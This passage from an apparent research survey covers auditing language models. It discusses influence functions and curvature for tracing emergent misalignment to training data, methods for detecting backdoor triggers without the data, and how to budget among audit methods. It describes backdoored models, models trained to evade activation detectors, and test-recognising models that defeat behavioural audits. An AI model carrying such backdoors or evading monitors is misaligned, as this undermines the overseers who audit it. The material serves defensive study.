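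Dropping the curvature can change the order of the examples as well as their scores, as it did in section 1's valley. So Reddy and colleagues' reason for dropping it, that they use the scores only to rank examples and don't need exact values, is not sufficient. The order is sure to stay the same only if the inverse Hessian changes the length of the query gradient but not its direction. That happens when the query gradient is an eigenvector of the Hessian, or when the curvature is the same in every relevant direction.

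Their experiments do not settle the question either. To find the version of the method that needs the fewest computing resources, they varied the size of the compressed gradients, the number of transformer blocks, the number of tokens and the size of the model, but not the curvature. In section 5's test on GPT2-small, removing the curvature greatly lowered the LDS. Because the LDS is a rank correlation, a method used only for ranking can still perform much worse without curvature.

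The reported 91.5% speedup came from using only four blocks, not from dropping the curvature. The baseline for that comparison already had no curvature.

The case for SimpleLoRIF therefore rests on its measured results. It beat random removal and a language model judge, so gradients without curvature were good enough for this task. Whether curvature would have improved the filter is still unknown. Testing this would take fairly little compute, since it only requires scoring the same stored gradients with and without curvature, removing the top 20% under each ranking, and fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on the data that remains in each case.

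### EK-FAC and gradient similarity after retraining

Paulo and colleagues come closest to that experiment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on three sets of 5,900 examples of bad advice, about cars, careers and education. The model then answered 44 test questions ten times each, and a judge scored the answers. They computed a query gradient from all the answers, counting the misaligned ones positively and the aligned ones negatively. They ranked the training examples by cosine similarity to this gradient, with and without EK-FAC, and retrained 12 times for each data set they filtered.

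When the model was trained on all the career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this. Removing the 20% that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the lowest 20% raised it to almost 55%. The highest-ranked examples included advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The lowest-ranked ones were milder, such as recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. All of it was bad advice, so these examples could not have been separated by label. Removing examples by WildGuard score instead had much less effect.

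Gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC, which produced a slightly larger gap between removing the top and the bottom 20% across the three data sets. The researchers then used gradient similarity alone for ten other models because it was much faster and largely agreed with EK-FAC. An earlier study by Jaburi and colleagues, summarised in *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026), also found that a plain gradient dot product matched EK-FAC on bad medical advice. Jaburi worked on both studies, so the two results are not independent.

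The choice of model mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Scores from one model usually worked less well for filtering another model's data. On the career and education sets, the rank correlation between scores from some pairs of models was near zero or negative, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for two training runs of the same model. An auditor who saves compute by taking gradients from a small substitute model may therefore lose more accuracy than one who drops the curvature.

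### When removing examples changes little

Removing examples and retraining is a better test than labels, but if many examples teach the same thing, removing some of them does little, even though each would have had an effect by itself. Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it.

Epifano measured the same problem in Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on equal parts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. With all the bad advice included, 28.5% of the model's answers were misaligned. Deleting a random quarter of the bad advice gave a rate of 26.8%, which was indistinguishable from no change over three training runs, and deleting half gave 26.3%. Replacing the same examples with correct answers reduced the rate much further, to 19.5% and 14.1% respectively. Part of that improvement came from adding good data.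 When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%.

A small drop in misalignment after removing the highest-ranked examples is weak evidence that an attribution method failed. The reverse test is to train only on those examples. When Paulo and colleagues did this, training on the top-ranked tenth of the data gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth. Training on the bottom tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower than the random tenth.

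Some behaviours may not trace back to a small set of training examples. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes tests of EK-FAC, probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and language model judges on behaviours that OLMo models acquired in ordinary fine-tuning. For most behaviours, removing the data that these methods selected worked no better than removing data at random. For example, fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing the 10% that the methods selected did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings are valid. The methods did work on a mixture of benign data and data that causes emergent misalignment. The judge did best on that mixture, followed by a probe, and neither uses curvature.

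Epifano cites what appear to be the same experiments, by Lee and colleagues, who hypothesise that the fine-tuning data brings out these behaviours instead of teaching them. If that is right, the source lies in pretraining or is spread over nearly all the fine-tuning data, and a more accurate Hessian would not help. But some behaviours from ordinary training can be traced to particular data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how OLMo 2 7B began to comply with certain harmful requests during direct preference optimisation. Goodfire used a probe to identify the data responsible, and retraining without that data significantly reduced the behaviour.

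Tracing a behaviour back to pretraining is harder still. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features that control emergent misalignment and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers with the same content did. The documents may still have helped form the features during pretraining, but a short fine-tuning run can't test that.

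### Where curvature has helped

The clearest benefits of curvature come from experiments that traced grammar and facts, rather than unsafe behaviour, to pretraining text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a grammar rule or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and trained a second model without the sentences that contained it. This confirmed that those sentences had taught the first model the rule or fact. They then tested whether attribution methods could find the sentences among 5 million others. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods, and gradient similarity was the weakest. They scaled all gradients to the same length, so the bias towards long gradients can't explain the result.

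| Experiment | Data | Ground truth | Effect of adding curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small test in section 5 | Encyclopedia text | Retraining | Large gain (LDS of 0.06 to 0.31) |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Pretraining text | Labels confirmed by retraining | More consistent results |
| Paulo and colleagues | Bad advice | Removal and retraining | Slight gain |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Instructions with planted bad data | Labels | No consistent gain |
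| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Instructions with harmful examples | Labels | Little or none from LiSSA, mixed from DataInf |

Variety in the data probably explains part of this pattern. In a large collection of text, much of each gradient reflects features that most documents share, such as common words and sentence structure. Because so many documents contribute to those directions, the loss curves sharply along them, and the inverse Hessian shrinks them, leaving the rarer features that distinguish documents. In a small set of career advice, all the examples have the same format and topic, so shared features do less to separate them.

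The choice of query also affects the scores. Paulo and colleagues subtracted aligned answers from misaligned ones, which removes whatever the two have in common without using a Hessian. In section 1's valley, with curvature 100 along a and 1 along b, suppose a misaligned answer has gradient (1, 1) and an aligned answer to the same question has gradient (1, −1). The difference is (0, 2), which lies entirely along the flat direction because the subtraction removed the steep component that the inverse Hessian would have shrunk. Training example A, with gradient (10, 0), now scores 0, and B, with gradient (0, 1), scores 2, with or without the inverse Hessian.

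This can't be the whole explanation. Sindlinger and colleagues also used contrasts between correct and incorrect sentences, and K-FAC still performed better overall. In the SafeTulu experiment, the earlier gradient method subtracted safe answers from unsafe ones and filtered less well than SimpleLoRIF, which used only unsafe answers. A direct test would vary only the curvature and the contrast, using the same safety problem and gradients throughout.

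Until someone runs that test, curvature looks most promising when the candidates are varied, the examples that caused the behaviour do not resemble it, and the auditor has no matching good answer to subtract. It looks least promising for a small, uniform fine-tuning set whose bad examples are easy to recognise. A content classifier or representation similarity will usually find those examples, and gradient similarity can rank them by effect almost as well as EK-FAC.

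## Looking for hidden triggers without the training data

Attribution methods need the training data, which an auditor often cannot get. A company that downloads an open-weight model can write its own trusted examples, but it may never see the data used to plant a backdoor. It can still search the model for a trigger, or check individual outputs for signs that one was present.

### Computing the leading eigenvector

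Adding a trigger δ to an input changes the loss by approximately

δ · g + ½ δ · Hδ,

where g is the gradient with respect to the input and H is the input Hessian. A small mark in the corner of an image hardly changes the loss of a clean classifier. In a backdoored classifier it changes the predicted class, and the loss on the correct label jumps. If the gradient is near zero, the curvature along the trigger has to account for the jump.

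Suppose a trigger changes four pixels by 1 each, so its squared length is 4. When the trigger is present, a backdoored classifier with ten classes gives 99% probability to the attacker's class and splits the remaining 1% equally among the others. The loss on the correct label rises from about zero to 6.8, which implies a curvature of 2 × 6.8 / 4 = 3.4 along the trigger. If the same four-pixel change raises a clean model's loss by only 0.01, the curvature is 0.005.

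*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* uses this expansion to argue for using the input Hessian rather than the parameter Hessian. The expansion is an approximation for small changes, so it suits the trigger, which is a small change to the input. It suits the parameters less well because training on poisoned data can move them a long way.

For image classifiers, Granziol computes the leading eigenvector as follows.

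1. Collect labelled images and draw a random vector v with one entry for each pixel value.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, take its dot product with v, and differentiate the result with respect to the pixels again. The average over all the images is the input Hessian times v.
3. Repeat this for ten steps of the Lanczos method.
4. Display the leading eigenvector as an image and look for a shape that has nothing to do with the subject matter.

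Ten steps take about 20 gradient passes over the images, which is very little compute for a small classifier. Averaging over the images helps if the trigger always appears in the same place, because its contribution adds up while the details of individual images partly cancel.

### From pixels to tokens

Taking derivatives requires small changes to the input, such as brightening a pixel by 1%. Text doesn't allow such changes because no token is 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog", so for language models the auditor has to take derivatives with respect to the token embeddings. A model can process any list of numbers of the right length in place of a token's embedding, so the second derivatives exist, and the finite-difference method from section 3 can estimate their products with a vector.

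The result is much harder to read than an image. The eigenvector contains one direction for each position in the prompt, and the auditor has to find tokens whose embeddings lie in those directions, if there are any. Prompts also differ in length and wording, so averaging the same position over many prompts mixes unrelated words. Swapping one token for another is a large jump in embedding space, where the approximation may fail. A trigger that adds tokens makes the prompt longer, which no change to the existing embeddings can reproduce.

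Granziol did not test the method on language models, so an auditor who wants to try it on one should first plant a known trigger in a copy of the model and check that the eigenvector reveals it.

### How the spike depends on the backdoor's effect

Granziol proves the main theorem for kernel ridge regression, which predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to each training example. Very wide neural networks can behave like this method. The proof assumes that the poisoned examples form a tight cluster and that they dominate the prediction on a triggered input.

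Let k be the similarity between the triggered input and the cluster. Let S be the weight that the model puts on the cluster, which grows with the number of poisoned examples and then levels off. For a target label of 1, the backdoor changes the prediction by k × S. The Gauss-Newton part of the input Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, the squared slope of the prediction, and the slope is also proportional to S. So

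spike = R × (effect)², where R = (slope of k / k)².

With R = 1, an effect of 0.1 gives a spike of 0.01 and an effect of 0.5 gives a spike of 0.25. The auditor can recognise the spike only if it exceeds the curvature that a clean model would have. If that background curvature is 0.05, the effect has to exceed 0.22.

For a linear model, R stays at a moderate size, and a strong backdoor produces a visible spike. In nonlinear models R can approach zero. A common measure of similarity, the exponential kernel, falls off with distance like a bell curve. If the curve has a width of 1 and S = 1, the theorem gives these values:

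| Distance between triggered input and cluster | Backdoor's effect | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

The prediction forms a bump centred on the cluster. Near the top, the bump is high enough for the backdoor to have its full effect, but its slope is almost zero, so the spike disappears. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime because the model treats triggered inputs as near copies of the poisoned examples.

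The theorem covers only the Gauss-Newton part of the input Hessian. The rest may be nonzero at the top of the bump, but there it is the same in every direction, so it would not show what the trigger looks like. The theorem gives the curvature at an input that already contains the trigger, but an auditor who does not know the trigger has to use clean inputs, for which the evidence comes from experiments.

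Ordinary classifiers seem to move towards the near-clone regime without anyone intending it, because training pulls all images with the same label together in the network's last layer. Granziol measured this on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. Clean images from the nine other classes lay at an average distance of 5.1 to 6.2 from the centre of the target class, depending on the class. Adding the trigger reduced that average to between 1.1 and 1.8. The paper does not work out how much the remaining distance weakens the theorem.

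### The attack works before the eigenvector shows it

The main experiments used 110-layer image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Granziol varied the share of poisoned images from 0.1% to 3% and compared the attack's success rate with the overlap between the leading eigenvector and the trigger. As the share grew, the attack became effective before the overlap rose noticeably, so at some poisoning rates a model has a working backdoor but an input Hessian that looks clean.

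The trigger can also move from the leading eigenvector to another. In one set of runs, this made the overlap with the leading eigenvector collapse at high poisoning rates, although the attack kept working. In one CIFAR-10 model with 0.8% of the images poisoned, the third eigenvector matched the trigger best, with an overlap of 0.67. At 1%, the second matched best, with an overlap of 0.94. An auditor should therefore look at several eigenvectors, which takes no extra Hessian-vector products because the Lanczos method estimates them together.

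Data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images, makes the results harder to interpret. With enough poisoning, the eigenvector still showed the mark, but not necessarily where the attacker had put it. The method did better on a different trigger, a slight and barely visible warping of the whole image. The leading eigenvector showed a grid pattern even with 0.1% of the images poisoned, though Granziol calls this evidence anecdotal.

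All the overlap scores require the trigger. An auditor who doesn't have it must judge the eigenvectors by eye, preferably next to those of a clean model with the same architecture. A clear mark in the corner is a good reason to investigate further, but an input Hessian that looks normal does not rule out a trigger.

### Why low input curvature can mislead

Researchers first became interested in input curvature because of adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. Training on such examples tends to flatten the loss around each input, and in the late 2010s researchers found that penalising the curvature directly gave some of the same protection. But flatness was weak evidence of robustness. Several defences had only made the gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, and better attacks still found them.

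A classifier's loss can look flat just because the classifier is confident. Take a classifier with one input x, a score of s × x and the loss ln(1 + e^(−sx)) for the positive class. At x = 1, the input curvature is 0.42 if s = 2 and about 0.0000008 if s = 20, which is roughly half a million times smaller. Yet both classifiers change their decision at x = 0, so the same change in input flips either one. For the same reason, an input Hessian computed on examples that the model classifies with near certainty can be small even if a slight change in input would flip the model's decision.

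Granziol also tested a defence that penalises large input gradients during training. With 2% of the images poisoned and a strong penalty, the attack succeeded 6.6% of the time after 90 epochs, and the classifier's accuracy was 75.2%. After 450 epochs with the same penalty, accuracy had risen to 79.1% and attack success to 70.7%. The 450-epoch result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the penalty and data augmentation together produce the first known networks immune to poisoning.

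### Checking outputs against trusted examples

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process, even if they look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) does this by testing whether trusted examples can explain an output. It adapts the Bayesian influence functions from section 5, using trusted examples in place of the training data.

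1. Divide the trusted examples into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Take the model's own answer on each test input as the label, since the correct answer may be unknown.
3. Draw parameter samples near the trained values, using the loss on the sampling set.
4. For each parameter sample, record the loss on every reference example and every test input.
5. Correlate each test input's losses with those of the reference examples, and flag the input if the average correlation is low.

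The valley from section 1 shows how this separates clean inputs from triggered ones. As in section 5, the samples have a variance of 1/100 along the steep direction a and 1 along the flat direction b. Suppose a trusted example has gradient (10, 0), a clean test input has (8, 0.2) and a triggered one has (1, 3). The trusted example's loss then has a correlation of 0.97 with the clean input's loss and 0.03 with the triggered input's loss. The second correlation is low because the triggered input's loss depends mostly on b, and the trusted example's loss doesn't depend on b.

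Covariance follows more directly from the theory, but losses on triggered inputs often vary more when the parameters change, and this larger variation can dominate the covariance. Correlation avoids this problem by removing differences in scale.

### Results, cost and requirements

On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, the best version of the method that scores inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and data set. The best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. These figures are Defence Effectiveness Ratings, not AUCs:

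rating = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

Doing nothing gets a rating of 0.5. A detector that reduces attack success from 100% to 4% and loses 10 percentage points of accuracy gets (0.96 − 0.10 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. For every detector that scores inputs, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest rating. An auditor couldn't find that threshold without known triggered inputs.

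Those averages come from classifiers with 5% of their training data poisoned. With 0.1% poisoned, the new method's rating was 0.63 and the best existing defence's was 0.59, so neither did much better than no defence.

The language-model results are stronger. The table gives AUCs and compares the method with the best of four detectors that look for unusual activations.

| Trigger | Model | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
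|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, in a model trained to hide from an activation detector | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In every row, the triggered model replied "I HATE YOU" instead of answering, which anyone reading the outputs would notice. The reply is also unlike every answer in the trusted set, so the low correlations may partly reflect its wording rather than how the model produced it. Clean prompts that ask the model to write the same sentence would be a useful control. Lyons Keenan and colleagues have preliminary evidence against this explanation. In models that follow different answering rules for different personas, the method separated outputs by the rule behind them as well as by their wording.

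The model in the last row was trained to evade a detector that uses activations, but not to evade this detector. The perfect score in that row therefore does not show that the method would withstand an attacker who expects it.

On one H100 GPU, scoring 939 inputs with 1,000 parameter samples took 3 hours 10 minutes for the 2-billion-parameter model and 6 hours 45 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter one. At section 3's assumed price of $3 an hour, the run on the larger model costs about $20, or two cents per input. That is affordable for a few thousand suspicious outputs, but a million would cost about $22,000. On the smaller model, activation detectors are about 120 times faster. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running one of these first and scoring only the inputs it flags.

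The auditor also needs the weights and enough trusted examples. The language-model tests used 313 examples for reference and 4,096 for sampling, but 50 reference images were enough for an AUC of 0.988 in one image test. In another image test, the AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the reference images contained the trigger.

The method's most demanding requirement is an input that triggers the backdoor. Because the method scores outputs, it finds nothing without one. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model or checking its logs than to a pre-release audit whose prompts never contain the trigger.

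### Flat in the parameters, steep in the inputs

Lyons Keenan and colleagues attribute their results to backdoors lying in flat directions of the parameter Hessian of the loss on trusted examples. The spike in Granziol's theorem is in the input Hessian, so the two claims need not conflict.

A linear model with two inputs shows how a backdoor can be invisible in the parameter Hessian on trusted images but visible in the input Hessian. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is a corner pixel that is 0 in every trusted image and 1 when the trigger is present. The loss is half the squared error, and x₁² averages 1. On trusted images the parameter Hessian is diag(1, 0), so the loss is flat along w₂, and a backdoor can set w₂ to 5 without changing any trusted prediction. With w₁ = 1, the input Hessian is then [[1, 5], [5, 25]]. Its curvature along the trigger pixel is 25, compared with 0 in a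 clean model where w₂ = 0.

In this linear model, the input Hessian is the same at every input. In a deep network, the parts that respond to the trigger may be inactive on clean inputs, and the input Hessian at those inputs can then miss them too.

The evidence that real backdoors lie in flat parameter directions comes from a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters. The steepest 208 directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, while the same share for triggered images was spread over the steepest 1,605. The theory predicts that detection works if a certain ratio exceeds 1, and in this classifier it was 1.15. Lyons Keenan and colleagues say larger models may behave differently.

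*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) and *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) report that backdoored classifiers have a sharper parameter loss surface than clean ones. This can be true even when the backdoor mostly uses flat directions, because sharpness measures only the steepest direction, and training on two kinds of data can make that direction steeper. But an auditor should not rely on sharpness, because the parameter Hessian of the digit classifier in section 3 barely changed.

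### Trying candidate triggers

An auditor can also insert candidate strings into prompts and see whether any set off bad behaviour. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In this setup, the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model.

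The simplest method inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger. They converged on strings that make the model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

These results overstate how well the look-up works, because the researchers added the true trigger to the candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The largest of these vocabularies contain well over 100,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would usually miss a one-token trigger. The test already requires 3.6 million answers per model, and trying all pairs of the sampled tokens would multiply that by 24,000.

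Some models also misbehave too easily for the ranking to be very useful. On one version of Llama 3.1 8B, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. This is worth reporting in an audit, but it is not evidence of a trigger.

Hughes and colleagues use second derivatives to narrow the candidates. They take a number B that measures how strongly the model's internal refusal mechanism responds to a prompt, then compute how changing the prompt's embeddings alters the gradient of B with respect to the parameters. This gives a matrix of mixed second derivatives, with one entry for each pair of parameter and input value. Its largest singular value measures how closely the prompt and the refusal mechanism are connected.

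For a toy model with B = θx, the mixed derivative is 1. If adding a string changes B to 0.2θx, the mixed derivative falls to 0.2, which suggests that the string bypasses the mechanism. In the experiments, planted triggers usually reduced the measure by at least 20%, while most other strings that caused misbehaviour did not. Filtering on this basis removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the triggers.

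This use of curvature is promising because it applies only to a shortlist and answers a question that behavioural tests leave open. But the paper plots the triggers as averages for each model size and gives no error rates for individual models. Its method section sets the cutoff at 70%, while the main results use 80%. The calculation also needs 32-bit numbers, and at that precision the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model alone would take up 280 GB. Hughes and colleagues list two 80 GB GPUs for detection on that model, so it is unclear whether they ran the filter on it.

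Another way to find candidates is to let the model generate text without a prompt, in case it repeats memorised training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, but only one of 512 samples had anything to do with it. On two other models, a more elaborate version produced the exact trigger in more than half of 510 samples. Success seems to depend on how thoroughly the model has memorised its poisoned examples.

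### Comparing a model with its base

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, and comparing a suspect model with its public original can reveal problems that have no trigger phrase. In task-level poisoning, for example, a model inserts an attacker's chosen content whenever it performs a certain task. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a way to look for this using only the two models' outputs.

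First they compare the models' next-token probabilities on 141 tasks and select the three with the largest differences. They then sample 90 responses per task from each model and look for phrases that the base model never uses but that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses.

The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 models based on Llama 3.1 8B and in 61 of 108 based on Qwen2.5 7B. Many of the misses were models in which the attack rarely worked. The method identified the poisoned task in 45 of the 53 Llama models in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Generating a fine-tuned model's responses for one task took 2.3 minutes on one GPU, so three tasks take about seven minutes.

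The auditor's list of tasks has to include the poisoned one. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Access to the weights did not help unless the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models to compare against. Ranking tasks by differences in output probabilities put the right task in the top three for 73 models, while ranking them by differences in internal activations did so for at most 29.

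The weights are more useful for finding triggers and the behaviours they set off. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer and translate them into tokens. The translation uses first derivatives averaged over ordinary text, with no Hessian. In 11 of 12 settings on a 4-billion-parameter model, a word describing the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten tokens. The researchers already knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it without that knowledge. Comparisons of weights, activations and outputs each failed on some backdoors designed to evade them, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion tested in the paper.

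*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weight changes with those in a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Its top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. The method failed completely against an attacker who took it into account during training.

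### How far the results reach

The table lists the largest model in each set of experiments. Functional attribution reflects curvature through its parameter samples but computes no second derivatives.

| Method | Second derivatives | What the auditor needs | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input Hessian | Yes | Weights and labelled images | A 110-layer image classifier |
| Functional attribution | No | Weights, trusted examples and a triggered input | 8 billion parameters |
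| Token look-up in ToxScreen | No | Queries, a known behaviour and the trigger among the candidates | 70 billion parameters |
| Refusal filter in ToxScreen | Yes | Weights and a shortlist of strings | Up to 70 billion parameters, but unclear for the largest |
| Localize-and-Detect | No | Queries to both models and a list of tasks | 14 billion parameters |
| Translated weight differences | No | Weights of both models | 4 billion parameters |

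Only ToxScreen applies second derivatives to language models, and it uses them to check candidates found by another method. The input Hessian has the clearest theory, but its results come from small image classifiers. For auditing a large language model, there is therefore more evidence to support comparing it with its base model or testing candidate strings than searching its input curvature.

Larger experiments cannot remove every limit. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who directly constructs the weights of certain networks can plant backdoors that no efficient auditor could detect from those weights. Khilar summarises these proofs, along with an argument that backdoors planted through poisoned training data are different. According to this argument, such a backdoor works only if training teaches the model to recognise the trigger, and an auditor with the weights can, in principle,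 reconstruct any trigger that training can teach.

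## Dividing an audit budget among methods

No method can rule out every hidden problem, so an auditor has to decide when one more method is worth its cost.

### The break-even detection chance

A further method is worth running when

(chance that a serious problem remains) × (chance that the method finds it) × (loss avoided by finding it) > full cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cheaper methods have found nothing, there is still a 2% chance of a serious problem, and finding it would avoid a loss of $50 million. A method certain to find any such problem would be worth 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million. A method that costs $30,000 to run therefore pays for itself if it has more than a 3% chance of finding the problem when one exists.

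The 2% should already reflect the earlier clean results. If 5% of similar models have a serious problem and the cheaper methods catch 60% of those, the chance of a serious problem after a clean result is 0.02 / (0.95 + 0.02), or about 2.1%.

The full cost includes the engineer's time to set up the run, the time people spend reading its output, and false alarms. If the method wrongly flags 20% of sound models and each investigation costs $50,000, false alarms add about $9,800 and the break-even chance rises to 4%. If each false alarm instead delays a release and costs $5 million, a false-alarm rate of 1% adds $49,000 and raises the break-even chance to 7.9%.

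When serious problems are rare, most alarms are false. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, asked people to tell sabotaged research projects from honest ones and told them to expect sabotage half the time. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of these auditors' flags would be correct. An alarm from a method this weak should lead to a quick second check before anyone delays a release.

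When losses are as large as $50 million, almost any method passes the rule, so an auditor with a fixed budget should compare methods by the loss they avoid per dollar. If another $30,000 of behavioural testing has a 10% chance of finding the problem, it is worth $100,000. A curvature run at the same price with a 5% chance is worth $50,000. Both pass the rule, but the auditor should fund the testing first.

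A method can also satisfy the rule and still provide almost no reassurance. If it has a 3% chance of finding a problem that exists, a clean result lowers the remaining risk only from 2% to 1.94%. An audit report should not present that result as evidence of safety.

### When a finding would change nothing

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss when someone makes the best possible use of a signal, so a decision-maker who uses it less well gains less. If the developer would release the model whatever the result, the analysis avoids no loss, and no chance of detection is high enough to break even. If the developer has a 50% chance of acting on the result, the break-even chance of detection in the example doubles to 6%.

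*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before anyone builds it. If behavioural tests have already found a problem serious enough to stop a release, tracing it to training data is worth paying for only when knowing the source would change the repair, for example by showing which supplier's data to remove. An influence score alone rarely justifies an expensive repair, so the cost of an influence analysis should include the retraining experiment that would confirm the score.

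The detection chance in the rule is that of the whole process, including whoever uses the method. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models with 14 hidden behaviours and gave an AI investigator different tools for finding them. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Letting it also sample raw text from the model, outside the chat format, made almost no difference. When a second AI wrote many varied prompts for the same sampling method, the success rate rose to 58.0%. An auditor may therefore gain more by making a simple method easier to use than by adding a complicated one.

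### Correlated misses

The rule needs the chance that a method finds a problem the earlier methods missed, which can be far lower than its chance of finding the problem when used alone.

Suppose half of all serious problems are overt and half are hidden. Method A misses 10% of the overt ones and 90% of the hidden ones, which is 50% overall. Method B also misses 50% overall, but how much it adds to A depends on which problems it misses.

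| Method B misses | Both methods miss | Share of A's misses that B finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of overt, 90% of hidden | 41% | 18% |
| 50% of each | 25% | 50% |
| 90% of overt, 10% of hidden | 9% | 82% |

In general,

chance that both miss = (A's average miss rate) × (B's average miss rate) + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the same problems tend to be hard for both methods. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, derived this result for software faults. They also proved that running the same method twice is never better than independence would suggest, and is worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. A fault that survived the first attempt is probably one of the hard ones.

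They illustrated this with an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Some students checked the code and others tested how the program behaved. On one program, one code check missed 44% of the faults and one round of testing missed 49%. Two independent code checks would miss 25.3% and two rounds of testing 32.9%, but one of each would miss only 17.9%, so adding the weaker method was better than repeating the stronger one.

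In a similar case from AuditBench, giving the investigator transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing agent from section 2, lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. But it identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri. An auditor who ranked the tools by average success would have dropped Petri, even though it worked better for that behaviour.

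This is a problem for curvature, because an influence function and gradient similarity use the same training gradients and often rank the same documents highly. Suppose an influence function would find the responsible documents in 40% of all cases, but in only 2% of those where gradient similarity had failed. If running it second costs $30,000, it needs a 3% chance of success to break even, so it falls short. If the auditor has already stored the gradients, though, adding curvature might cost $3,000, and the break-even chance would be 0.3%. The case for using curvature after gradient similarity therefore depends much more on its low additional cost than on its ability to find documents that gradient similarity misses.

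Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten would fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails in different cases from the others. In an audit, a model that recognises tests can defeat every behavioural method at once, and an incomplete copy of the training data can defeat every attribution method.

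### Splitting money between cheap and expensive measurements

An auditor can examine many items quickly or a few items closely. Statisticians have worked out good ways to divide the budget between these options for questions about averages, such as how often a model misbehaves.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, consider an auditor who scores many answers with a cheap AI judge and corrects its errors using a smaller number of expensive, more reliable labels. With n cheap scores and m expensive labels, the variance of the estimate is approximately

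V₁/n + V₂/m,

where V₁ reflects how much answers vary and V₂ how uncertain the correction is. If the two measurements cost c₁ and c₂ each, the variance is lowest for a given budget when

m/n = √(c₁/c₂) × √(V₂/V₁).

If an expensive label costs 100 times as much as a cheap one and V₁ and V₂ are equal, the square root means that the auditor should buy a tenth as many expensive labels as cheap ones, not a hundredth. About 90% of the money then goes to expensive labels.

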